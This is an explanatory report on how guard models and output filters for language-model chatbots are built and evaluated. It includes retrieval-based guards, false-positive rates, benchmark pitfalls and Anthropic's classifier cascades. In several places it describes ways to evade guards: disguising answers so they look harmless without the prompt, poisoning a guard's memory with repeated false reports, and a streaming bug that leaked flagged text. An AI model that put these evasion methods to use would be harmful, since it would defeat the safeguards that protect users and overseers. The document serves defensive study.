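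To see how much the library matters, the researchers tested Class-RAG on I2P++, a dataset unlike the one it was trained on. They added between 212 and 1,691 new entries to the main library. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect guard. They averaged results for ordinary prompts and eight disguised versions, such as prompts with misspellings or extra punctuation.

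| New entries in the library | Area under the curve, I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The first 212 entries helped more than the next 1,479. But the new entries came from I2P++ and one other dataset, so many resembled the test prompts. The experiment shows that examples similar to the traffic are valuable, not that any larger library is better. On the original dataset, CoPro, the same language model fine-tuned without a library already scored perfectly on ordinary prompts, so the library could help only with disguised ones. It raised the average from 0.908 to 0.938.

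Retrieving more entries for each verdict also helped, but the gains shrank. With the full library, the area on I2P++ was 0.632 with two entries, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight. Going from six to eight added only 0.006, and every extra entry makes the guard's input longer.

To test whether the guard follows its library, Chen and colleagues also reversed every label and removed the explanations. The verdict changed to "unsafe" for 99.49% of safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.29% of unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to the underlying model, Llama 3, which had already learned from its safety training what to treat as unsafe. Reversing every label is more drastic than any normal policy change, but the result suggests that new entries can make this guard stricter much more easily than they can make it more permissive.

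### Earlier cases as demonstrations

An agent's output includes actions, such as querying a database, and a guard can check many of these with code. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) stores worked examples of such checks. The operator supplies the rules, a description of the agent, the user's request and a log of the agent's output. GuardAgent then retrieves the stored cases with the most similar wording, measured by how many single-character changes would turn one text into the other. A language model uses these cases as examples to write a plan for the check and then a short program, which is run to produce the verdict.

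One test used a hospital agent and rules about which databases physicians, nurses and administrators may see. With GPT-4 as its language model, GuardAgent gave the right verdict on 98.7% of 316 requests. GPT-4 alone, with the same rules and number of demonstrations, was right on 97.5%. When the guard also had to name every forbidden item in a request, GuardAgent scored 97.5% and GPT-4 alone scored 67.9%. A program that compares the request with the written list of permitted databases avoids errors like one made by a model judging without code, which added the diagnosis database to a nurse's list because the request needed it.

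It is hard to tell how much the stored cases contribute. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 90.8% when the researchers removed both the cases and the ready-made functions that the program normally calls. In the main hospital test, GuardAgent retrieved one case from a memory that started with only one, so at first it had no other case to choose.

### Later libraries and memories

Researchers have since changed what such libraries contain. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes the Contextual Policy Engine, which retrieves policy documents instead of the examples Class-RAG uses, so editing a document changes later classifications without any training. *AGrail* (2025) criticises GuardAgent for depending on contexts that people must specify by hand, and has an agent's guard store safety checks and refine them in use. *ShieldAgent* (2025) criticises GuardAgent for still relying on its model's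 internal knowledge, and enforces explicit written policies instead. For content moderation, *CARO* (2026) moves back towards training, because Class-RAG can draw analogies only from cases already in its database.

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), developed by researchers at Google and Seoul National University, keeps the guard model fixed and builds a memory from mistakes that users report. A language model turns the reports into general statements, such as that sharing public information is appropriate even for people in confidential jobs. Where similar cases have different labels, LiSA also writes narrower rules. The guard reads any statements and rules relevant to a new case, and if there are none, it decides without them.

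A general statement based on one report may be wrong, so LiSA uses it only after enough evidence has accumulated. If *s* reports support the statement and *c* contradict it, its confidence is a low quantile of the distribution

Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*),

which describes how accurate the statement might be, given those reports. With the 5% quantile and no contradictions, confidence is 0.22 after one supporting report and 0.76 after ten. Both statements have been right every time, but only the second has much evidence behind it. In simulated use on three benchmarks, LiSA raised the guard's average F1 from 0.818 to 0.962.

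A library of attacks can also make a guard block harmless requests that resemble attacks. To address this, *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs the conditions for blocking a request with a description of similar requests that the guard must allow. For example, an entry might block a request that uses a fictional story to get working details of a weapon, but allow a discussion of how to defend against that weapon. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for agents, Membrane refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, while other guards with adaptive memories refused 28% to 53% and fixed guards refused 73% to 85%. The comparison favours the guards with memories, because they had already learned from other tasks in the same benchmark.

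### One policy change, made both ways

Suppose the pharmacy decides that a reply may quote a dose above the label's maximum if that dose is on the customer's prescription. A reply may then say "Your doctor has prescribed ten a day" but still may not say "Ten a day is fine for anyone."

With a fine-tuned guard, the pharmacy's developers would first add the exemption to what the rules permit. A language model could then write several hundred replies that quote a prescription and an equal number that recommend the same dose without a prescription. The developers would need to find and relabel any old training examples that contradict the exemption, retrain the guard and choose a new threshold. They would also have to rerun their earlier tests, since retraining can change verdicts on unrelated cases.

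The usual complaint about fine-tuned guards is that changing the policy requires new or relabelled data and more training, as both *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) note. Generating examples from written rules speeds up the update, and Sharma and colleagues used it to fix weaknesses without collecting data by hand, but the guard still has to be retrained and tested.

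With a guard like Class-RAG, the developers would add a few permitted replies that quote a prescription, along with similar replies that are forbidden. They would then relabel any contradictory entries and update the index, and the new policy could be in force the same afternoon. But they should test the change carefully, because it makes the policy more permissive. If the guard treats all high doses as dangerous, it may ignore the new entries, as Class-RAG did with most of the reversed labels.

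People can read Class-RAG's stored entries, as they can with CaseLaw, whereas the rules behind a fine-tuned guard show only what its developers intended it to learn. Chen and colleagues trained Class-RAG to give its answer first, then name the entries it relied on and explain its reasons, but in use it generates only one token to save time. So a moderator can see which four entries were retrieved but can't tell which of them affected the answer.

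Lookup also takes more computation for each verdict, since software has to search the library and the guard has to read the retrieved entries. A pharmacy that checks a few thousand replies a day and often changes its policy would probably still spend less on lookup than on repeated retraining. A company that checks millions of replies under a stable policy would have more reason to fine-tune.

A fine-tuned guard is more consistent than one that relies on lookup because it uses the same parameters for every reply until the next training run. With lookup, two replies that differ by a few words can retrieve different entries and get different verdicts. For example, with its full library, Class-RAG's score on I2P++ fell from 0.791 for ordinary prompts to 0.318 when the researchers disguised the prompts by inserting punctuation inside words. On CoPro, which it had been trained on, its score stayed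 at 1.000. These results suggest that the punctuation disrupted retrieval but did little harm to what the guard had learned in training, although CoPro may simply be easier.

### Missing cases, wrong entries and irrelevant matches

Fine-tuned guards can fail when their training data leaves out a kind of case, even a harmless one. Sharma and colleagues trained versions of their guards without the examples generated from the permitted side of the constitution, keeping only the pool of ordinary conversations. Including the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because a guard that hasn't seen them gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions. Its developers then have to raise the threshold for blocking, which lets more attacks through.

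Even with these examples, the guards made more mistakes near the boundary of the policy. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder set of scientific questions. On real users' conversations about chemistry, they blocked a further 3.4% that the guarded model would have answered. The average of 0.38 percentage points is much lower because most people on Claude.ai are not asking about chemistry. Larger guards generally did better on the technical questions, so increasing the guard's size may be another remedy besides adding examples.

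A library can have the same gap. Class-RAG scored only 0.229 on the ordinary prompts in I2P++ before Chen and colleagues added similar entries to its library. It always retrieves the four nearest entries, however distant they are, so the guard may compare a new kind of prompt with four barely related examples. LiSA's guard can decide without its memory when it finds nothing relevant there. Membrane uses a language model to check whether each retrieved entry applies and discards those that don't, but this takes extra computation and the language model can be wrong.

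Wrong entries are a particular danger when users' reports feed the library. Kim and colleagues simulated such errors by reversing the labels on some reports. The table gives average F1 on the three benchmarks.

| What the guard can look up | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Individual past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| General statements (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
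| General statements and narrower rules (LiSA) | 0.962 | 0.917 |

General statements help more than individual cases when the reports are correct, because one statement applies to many situations. For the same reason, one wrong statement can do more harm than one wrong case. LiSA's evidence requirement limits this harm. When 20% of the reports were wrong, LiSA without this requirement had an F1 of 0.854, slightly lower than the F1 with individual cases.

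These errors were random, but a customer who wanted to weaken the pharmacy's guard could submit the same false report many times and make a bad rule look well supported. When Choi and colleagues deliberately poisoned Membrane's memory, the success rate of attacks changed by less than one percentage point. Even so, the pharmacy would be wise to have a pharmacist approve any new entry that permits a higher dose.

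### Why designers combine them

Fine-tuning and lookup fail in different circumstances, so each can compensate for some of the other's failures. A fine-tuned guard still has its training when retrieval finds nothing useful, and developers can correct a guard's mistake by updating the library before they have time to retrain the guard. Class-RAG already combines the two methods by fine-tuning its language model to use retrieved examples.

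Some information must be looked up, such as whether a customer has a prescription for ten tablets a day. The distinction between a recommendation and a warning will rarely change, so the pharmacy could train its guard to recognise it and have software look up the label, the prescription and any recent policy changes. Once an exemption has proved sound in use, the pharmacy could add its entries to the next round of training.

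After fine-tuning, the guard must still follow the entries it retrieves. Sharma and colleagues found that their guards performed better when built from a model without safety training. They suggest that safety training teaches a model a definition of harm that can conflict with the policy it has to learn. Similarly, a guard trained too heavily on the pharmacy's old policy could keep applying it when new entries contradict it. The developers could reduce this risk by varying the labels on retrieved entries during training, much as LPG's developers varied the rules, so that the guard learns to use the entry instead of a memorized dose.

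## How often output filters are wrong

Any guard the pharmacy builds will make some mistakes. The pharmacy needs to know how many dangerous replies the guard will miss and how many useful ones it will block. Published scores can mislead on both points, partly because forbidden outputs are far more common in tests than in real use.

### Precision, recall and rare violations

Let TP be the number of forbidden outputs that a filter flags and FN the number it passes. Let FP be the number of permitted outputs it flags and TN the number it passes. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are forbidden, and recall is the share of forbidden outputs that the filter flags:

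precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN).

The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of permitted outputs that the filter flags.

Suppose a chatbot writes one million replies, of which 100 are forbidden. A filter catches 95% of the forbidden replies (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 95 forbidden replies and about 5,000 permitted ones, so fewer than 2% of the replies it flags are forbidden. The table shows how this share changes with the false-positive rate.

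| False-positive rate | Forbidden replies flagged | Permitted replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.005% | 95 | 50 | 66% |

Better recall would hardly help. If the filter caught all 100 forbidden replies at the 0.5% rate, its precision would still be only 2.0%. For a filter with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, where a share *π* of outputs is forbidden,

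precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

When *π* is tiny, precision depends mostly on how *f* compares with it.

Low precision is not always a serious problem. If the pharmacy sends 3,000 replies a day, a rate of 0.5% means about 15 wrongly blocked drafts, which a pharmacist could read, although the customers would have to wait. At the same rate, a service that sends ten million replies a day would need people to read 50,000 drafts.

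If one reply in 10,000 is forbidden, people would have to read about a million replies to find 100 violations, so researchers build test sets in which violations are common. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) used 1,445 prompts, 65% of them harmful. If 65% of the chatbot's replies were forbidden, the same filter would have a precision of 99.7% and an F1 of 97.3%, compared with an F1 of 3.7% when one reply in 10,000 is forbidden.

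Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common violations are, so they are more useful for predicting performance in real use, provided the test cases resemble the real ones. But a small test can't measure a low false-positive rate. Young's set has 510 harmless prompts, so a filter with a 0.5% rate would make two or three false positives on average. A filter with a 0.05% rate would usually make none, but the filter with the 0.5% rate would also make none about one time in 13.

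### Public prompts and new ones

In a study published in November 2025, Young tested ten guard models that anyone can download, using about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Each guard judged every prompt once. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for six of the guards.

| Guard | All prompts | Harmless | Harmful | Public | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
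| WildGuard-7B | 82.8 | 91.8 | 78.0 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 81.0 | 88.0 | 77.1 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 51.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 55.5 | 65.7 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4 | 97.3 | 21.8 | 51.1 | 24.8 |

Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard overall, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had a gap of only 6.5 points.

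One possible explanation is contamination, where a guard's training data included prompts from the public collections. The guard could then classify those prompts correctly without being able to do the same for similar ones. Young acknowledges that the test can't prove this. The new prompts are also less explicit than many of the public ones, so they may be harder to classify. Some are questions about how an organisation would detect or defend against an attack, and letting them through may have been correct.

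The mix of prompts also affects the gap. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts are harmless, compared with about 500 of the 1,300 public ones, so a guard that passes nearly everything will look much worse on the new set. Suppose Llama Guard 3 8B had caught 21.8% of harmful prompts and passed 97.3% of harmless ones in both sets. It would still have had a gap of about 24 points, and its actual gap was 26. The same calculation accounts for only 3 of Qwen3Guard's 57 points. (The counts are approximate, because the sources listed in the paper add up to 1,545 prompts.)

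Chance doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's gap either. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new prompts, which puts the guard's accuracy on prompts like these between about 26% and 42%, far below 91%. But the margin is too wide to say with confidence that WildGuard is better than Qwen3Guard on new prompts. The true margin may be even wider, because Young wrote the prompts in groups with a common theme, and a guard that misses one prompt in a group is likely to miss others.

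Young recommends choosing guards mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. That seems wrong if it means preferring the guard with the smallest gap between its accuracy on familiar prompts and on new ones. A guard that guessed at random would have no gap, and Granite Guardian 3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts while wrongly flagging a third of the harmless ones. Accuracy on new prompts and the error rate on harmless prompts are more useful than the gap.

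NVIDIA's Nemotron guard answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict on it in 13.6% of cases, and Granite Guardian 3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. A developer can limit the harm from this by having ordinary code treat any output other than a recognised verdict as a failed check.

### Tests on responses

Young tested only prompts, so these results don't show how well the same guards would judge a model's replies. Several papers from 2026 do test guards on replies, and they mostly report F1.

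*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports an F1 of 61.9% for Llama Guard 3 8B, 60.0% for the larger Llama Guard 4 and 72.9% for a version of the Nemotron guard. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a two-billion-parameter guard that writes only a label averaged 77.3%, while a three-billion-parameter guard that reasons first averaged 76.6%. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report 83.6% for their own guard, which scores a reply token by token. These averages come from different collections of benchmarks, so they don't rank the guards reliably.

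They would also be much lower in ordinary use. In the six benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues used, between 17% and 57% of the responses are unsafe.

A guard may even do well on such benchmarks without relying much on the reply. Lenin and colleagues found that nearly all the unsafe replies in their first training set were harmful from the first token, so a guard could often predict the label from the question. To check for this, they paired a safe and an unsafe reply to the same question. A guard trained on the first set handled only 13.9% of these pairs correctly. They then trained it on about 106,000 more replies, half of them safe, designed around its mistakes. Averaging the parameters of the old and new versions raised F1 on the six benchmarks from 72.8% to 83.6% and reduced false positives by 38%.

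Harmful content can also be hard to recognise when it is written in technical terms. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had experts label a test set of 2,275 examples on finance, medicine and law. Their guard, trained on the same three subjects, beat WildGuard by up to 15.3% on responses and 8.9% on prompts. Its training examples came from the same dataset as the test set, which probably helped it. Even so, a guard that scores well on general benchmarks may not judge a pharmacy's replies about medicines equally well.

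### Verdicts that change when documents are attached

The pharmacy's assistant retrieves a product label before it answers, and the guard may see that label too. In October 2025, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether such documents affect a guard's verdict. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation.)

To test five guards, She and colleagues collected 6,795 harmful questions and attached to each the five Wikipedia passages that matched it best. Eight language models answered the questions with these passages in their prompts, producing 54,179 responses. The guards then judged each response twice, once with the bare question and once with the question and passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general gpt-oss models with a safety policy in the prompt. The response was the same both times and the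 passages were harmless, so the researchers argue that the verdict should have been the same too.

On average, 8.4% of verdicts changed, ranging from roughly 5% to 15% across the guards. When the guards judged only the questions, 10.9% changed.

A changed verdict may be a correction, so the researchers labelled 150 of the changed verdicts on responses by hand. In 64% of these cases, the guard had gone from right to wrong. If the sample is typical, the passages turned about 5.4% of all verdicts from right to wrong and about 3.0% from wrong to right. Accuracy would fall by only 2.4 percentage points, so a developer who looked at accuracy alone would miss most of the changes. Llama Guard 4 went from right to wrong in 80% of its sampled cases and Llama Guard 3 in 33%, although each figure comes from just 30 cases.

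A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. The smaller gpt-oss model, the least stable guard on responses, had a change rate of 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Irrelevant passages caused slightly fewer changes than relevant ones for four of the five guards. A different search method reduced the changes for four of the guards but did not eliminate them.

The researchers suggest that harmless reference text makes guards more likely to give a verdict of "safe". The evidence is that, in the tests on questions, adding passages made guards miss more harmful questions and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones.

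Neither of the two remedies tested worked very well. Setting the larger gpt-oss model to reason at greater length reduced the changes by about 1.5 percentage points on responses and 0.5 on questions. With the same setting, the smaller model ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases. Instructing the guards to ignore the retrieved passages reduced the changes for all five on responses. On questions, it reduced them for only three, and for four of the five a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

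The pharmacy can't hide the label from its guard entirely, because the label contains the maximum dose. But it could run separate checks and give the label only to the one that compares doses, since checks for abuse or personal data don't need it.

### Harmless text that filters block

Lenin and colleagues describe three ways an output filter can wrongly flag a reply. The reply may cover a dangerous subject at a level of detail the policy permits, such as explaining overdose thresholds to a nurse. It may contain a word used harmlessly that also has a dangerous meaning, such as "shoot" in photography advice. Or the filter may flag the reply because the question was alarming, before it has processed any of the reply's substance.

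*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured false positives for nine guardrails, some in two versions, on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The highest false positive rate was 8.3% on the ordinary instructions and 22.1% on the harmful-sounding prompts. The 22.1% came from a guardrail that checks only the prompt. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of the harmful-sounding prompts when it checked only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when it also checked the reply.

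False-positive rates on deliberately difficult prompts overstate how often a filter would interrupt the average user. Anthropic's 2025 guards, for example, wrongly flagged hard science questions far more often than ordinary conversations. But an average over all users can understate the rate for people who regularly ask about a sensitive subject. Almost every customer of the pharmacy asks about drugs, doses or side effects, so the pharmacy should measure its false-positive rate on its own harmless replies, including many that warn about overdose.

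### Other languages

Guards tend to be less reliable outside English. *Exstill* (2026), a report by a computer chip developer, compares six guards on responses in English and five other languages. All six had lower F1 scores in the other languages, by 1.2 to 8.0 percentage points. The weakest guard lost the most, falling from 68.1% to 60.1%. These scores are somewhat inflated because some guards have a "controversial" category, which the researchers counted as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gave the better result.

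Wang and colleagues' tests include 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. Given only the prompts, WildGuard let through 79.7% of them, compared with an average of 35.2% across nine kinds of attack. Llama Guard let through 95.2%, compared with an average of 70.4%. The other attacks differ from the Bengali prompts in more than language, so language may not explain the whole difference.

Without a guardrail, Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to 4.4% of the Bengali prompts. When Llama Guard checked the replies, harmful ones still got through for 4.1% of the prompts. In counts, the model wrote about 14 harmful replies and Llama Guard let through 13. WildGuard let through 11, and GuardReasoner, a guard that reasons before its verdict, let through 7. Fourteen replies are too few for a good estimate of recall, but these results give no sign that output filters work well in Bengali.

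Training on more languages may help. Lenin and colleagues trained a second guard on about a million conversations in 17 languages, and it reached an F1 of 83.1% on responses in those languages, compared with 78.1% for the best existing guard. The new guard probably had an advantage because its training and test data share an origin. A language's average score can also hide weaker performance on its dialects, so a pharmacy whose customers write in a regional dialect would need to test replies in that dialect.

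### What a single accuracy figure hides

The filter in the million-reply example is 99.5% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a paper about a Chinese-language guard, reports F1 instead, because accuracy can mislead when one kind of case is much more common than the other.

Accuracy is also misleading when most cases are harmful, as in Young's test. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% and the eight-billion version 48.4%. Young takes this as evidence that smaller guards can be better, but the smaller guard flags far more messages, both harmful and harmless. In ordinary traffic, where almost every message is harmless, the larger guard would be right about 97% of the time and the smaller one about 64%.

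Recall can overstate how much protection a guard adds, because it counts every harmful case equally, including those the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested four guards on harmful prompts with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%. Among indirectly worded requests, the guards caught 26% to 63% of those the guarded model refused, but only 4% to 55% of those it answered. Llama Guard 3 had the lowest recall in both groups. Its recall was 15% across all the indirect requests, but only 4% on those the model answered.

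Wang and colleagues propose measuring guardrails on security, efficiency and utility. They use two measures of security. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer past both the guarded model and the guardrail. For a guardrail that checks prompts, the pass rate is the share of attacks it lets through, even if the model then refuses. For one that checks outputs, it is the share of attacks that produce a harmful response the guardrail misses. Efficiency covers the delay and GPU memory use that the guardrail adds. Utility is the false-positive rate on harmless prompts.

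The two measures of security help separate the guardrail's contribution from the model's. When Llama Guard checked prompts for Llama 3 8B, it passed 70.4% of attacks on average, but only 22.7% succeeded. With no guardrail, 23.7% succeeded, so Llama 3's own refusals stopped most of the attacks and Llama Guard lowered the success rate by only one percentage point.

The framework also shows the drawbacks of a strong defence. The version of GuardReasoner that checks prompts had the lowest attack success rate, at 13.5%, but it used the most memory, was among the slowest, and had one of the higher false-positive rates.

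Wang and colleagues then rescale five measures to run from 0 to 1 and average them with equal weight. This single score brings back the problem the framework was meant to solve. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, came first although it let through 59.7% of attacks, and the version of GuardReasoner with the lowest attack success rate came last. Equal weighting makes memory use as important as stopping attacks, yet memory use would hardly matter to a pharmacy that rents its guard over the internet.

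The separate measures would be more useful to the pharmacy as limits. It could rule out any guard that delays a reply by more than two seconds or wrongly blocks more than 15 of its 3,000 daily replies. It could then choose the remaining guard that catches the largest number of dangerous drafts in a test set written by its pharmacists.

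## Output filters that see the prompt, and checks in sequence

A customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether she can take paracetamol and ibuprofen at the same time, and the assistant answers, "Yes, both together." For most adults this is ordinary advice. Another customer asks about ibuprofen and naproxen and gets the same answer, which is bad advice because the two drugs belong to the same family of painkillers and taking both raises the risk of stomach bleeding.

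An output filter that reads only the reply sees the same three words in both cases, so it must give them the same score. At any threshold, it will either block the good answer or pass the bad one. A bigger model or a clearer policy wouldn't help, because the information that separates the two cases is in the question. The guard function *F*(*u*, *w*) of Amer and colleagues includes that information by taking both the prompt *u* and the output *w*. A filter that leaves out *u* can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy treats the same words the same way after every prompt.

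Someone seeking forbidden information can exploit this gap by getting the model to phrase a harmful answer so that it looks innocent without the prompt.

Disguising an answer tends to make it less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on science questions from GPQA under two attacks that disguise the output in ways a reader could undo without the prompt. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two figures suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

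### Judging half a reply

The pharmacy also has to decide when the filter should run. It could wait until the model has written the whole reply. Suppose the assistant writes 50 tokens a second and a reply has 300 tokens. The customer, who could start reading almost at once without a filter, would look at an empty box for six seconds plus however long the check takes. Sharma and colleagues write that a practical safeguard must, among other things, preserve a quick first word and a steady flow of text.

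A filter that runs while the model is writing avoids most of the delay but has to assess incomplete text. After "Twelve tablets a day is", the next words might be "an overdose, so call a doctor" or "fine for a bad back". Stopping the reply at that point may block a warning, but letting it continue may allow the customer to read bad advice before the filter reacts.

The output guard that Sharma and colleagues built in 2025 estimates at each token the probability that the complete reply, including the part not yet written, will be harmful. If the guard stops a reply partway, the customer may already have read some of it.

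Test results can hide this weakness. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their guards on recorded attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the guard flagged the reply at any point, even near the end. They acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeed.

Bugs in the software around a filter can also let flagged text through. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have found an attack that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged the reply. That is nearly 100 words, enough to answer many questions completely.

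The pharmacy's replies are short, so it could release them one sentence at a time. A sentence of 25 tokens would take half a second to generate, a delay few customers would notice. The filter would rarely have to check an incomplete sentence, but it would still need the earlier sentences as input, because whether "this amount is perfectly safe" is true depends on the amount given in the previous sentence.

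### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Anthropic's January 2026 system began with an exchange classifier, which evaluates an output together with the prompt that produced it. This classifier replaced two guards, one for prompts and one for outputs.

The exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone and can refuse it before the guarded model writes anything. As the model writes, the classifier judges each batch of new tokens in the context of everything before it. The software stores the classifier's intermediate calculations so that it can process only the new tokens instead of rereading the whole conversation for every batch.

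Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned a prompt guard on examples generated from written rules and found that, without special training, it also worked on exchanges.

To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid outside testers to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a serious failure if it obtained answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Language models graded the detail against a list of points for each question.

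The older pair of guards had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, a little less than half the rate. Four of the attacks on the older guards got answers to all eight questions, and their discoverers reported working an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

Access to the prompt may not account for the whole improvement. The exchange classifier was built from Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger and more capable model than the older output guard. The larger model also made the new design about 50% more expensive. The two systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, but Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the guard. A fairer test of the prompt's effect would run the same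 classifier on the same outputs with and without the prompts.

Context can also mislead a guard. A study by She and colleagues found that attaching harmless documents changed some verdicts, and Lenin and colleagues found that an alarming question can make a guard flag a harmless reply. An exchange classifier could still make both kinds of mistake.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running an expensive classifier on all of them wastes computation. Anthropic's next step was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a costlier classifier. If the cheap check costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per exchange, the expensive one costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the cheap one escalates a share *e* of exchanges, the average cost is

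*c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* · *c*<sub>2</sub>.

In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so escalating fewer exchanges would save little.

The cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from the new second-stage classifier rather than from running the checks in sequence. That classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, by itself needed three times less computation than its predecessor.

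False alarms from a first-stage classifier are tolerable because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. Misses are more serious because the second classifier never receives them. If the first stage escalates a share *r*<sub>1</sub> of harmful exchanges and the second stage blocks a share *r*<sub>2</sub> of those, the recall of the cascade is *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub>. If those shares are 98% and 95%, the cascade's recall is 93.1%, lower than either. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

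According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a cascade with a different kind of first stage, a fast classifier that only determines the topic, such as whether a text is about biology. Sensitive topics then go to a second check that takes more compute. This suits a general chatbot, where few conversations are about biology. It would save the pharmacy almost no compute, since nearly every conversation there is about medicines.

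Some systems that monitor AI agents also use cascades. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token and escalate possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events, which would be far too slow to do at every token.

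### A probe as the first check

Since the first stage used most of the cascade's compute, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses the guarded model's activations and needs almost no extra compute. The probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing. When the score passes a threshold, the software runs a separate exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

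In a trial on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The compute formula now gives roughly 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

The second classifier doesn't overrule the probe. Instead, the software combines their scores:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 · *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 · *z*<sub>classifier</sub>.

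Each *z* is a score before conversion to a probability, and a positive score means harm is more likely than not. Suppose the threshold is 0, the probe scores an exchange at 1.0 and the classifier scores it at −3.0. The combined score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, so the reply continues. If the scores are 2.0 and −1.0, the combined score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the software stops the reply even though the classifier alone would have passed it.

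The weights are close to equal. In earlier experiments on recorded attacks, equal weights did almost as well as the best ones. The researchers chose the best weights using the same attacks they tested them on, which inflates the measured performance, but probably only slightly because they had only one number to choose.

The system refused 0.05% of queries during the trial. Out of 100,000 exchanges, the probe would escalate about 5,500 and the system would refuse about 50, so the second stage clears more than 99% of what it receives. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

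### The four systems compared

The table sets out Anthropic's results for the four designs. The computation figures are relative to the older pair of guards.

| System | Computation | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output guards | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
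| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computation the exchange classifier needed. If the older guards added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues estimated for the 2025 version, the final system would add less than 1%.

The evidence on serious failures is weaker because there were so few. The final system had one in about 198,000 attempts. At the cascade's failure rate, that many attempts would produce between one and two on average, so the result doesn't show that adding the probe made the system more robust. The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group, which had 8 serious failures in about 993,000 queries. At the older guards' rate, they would have had 18 or 19.

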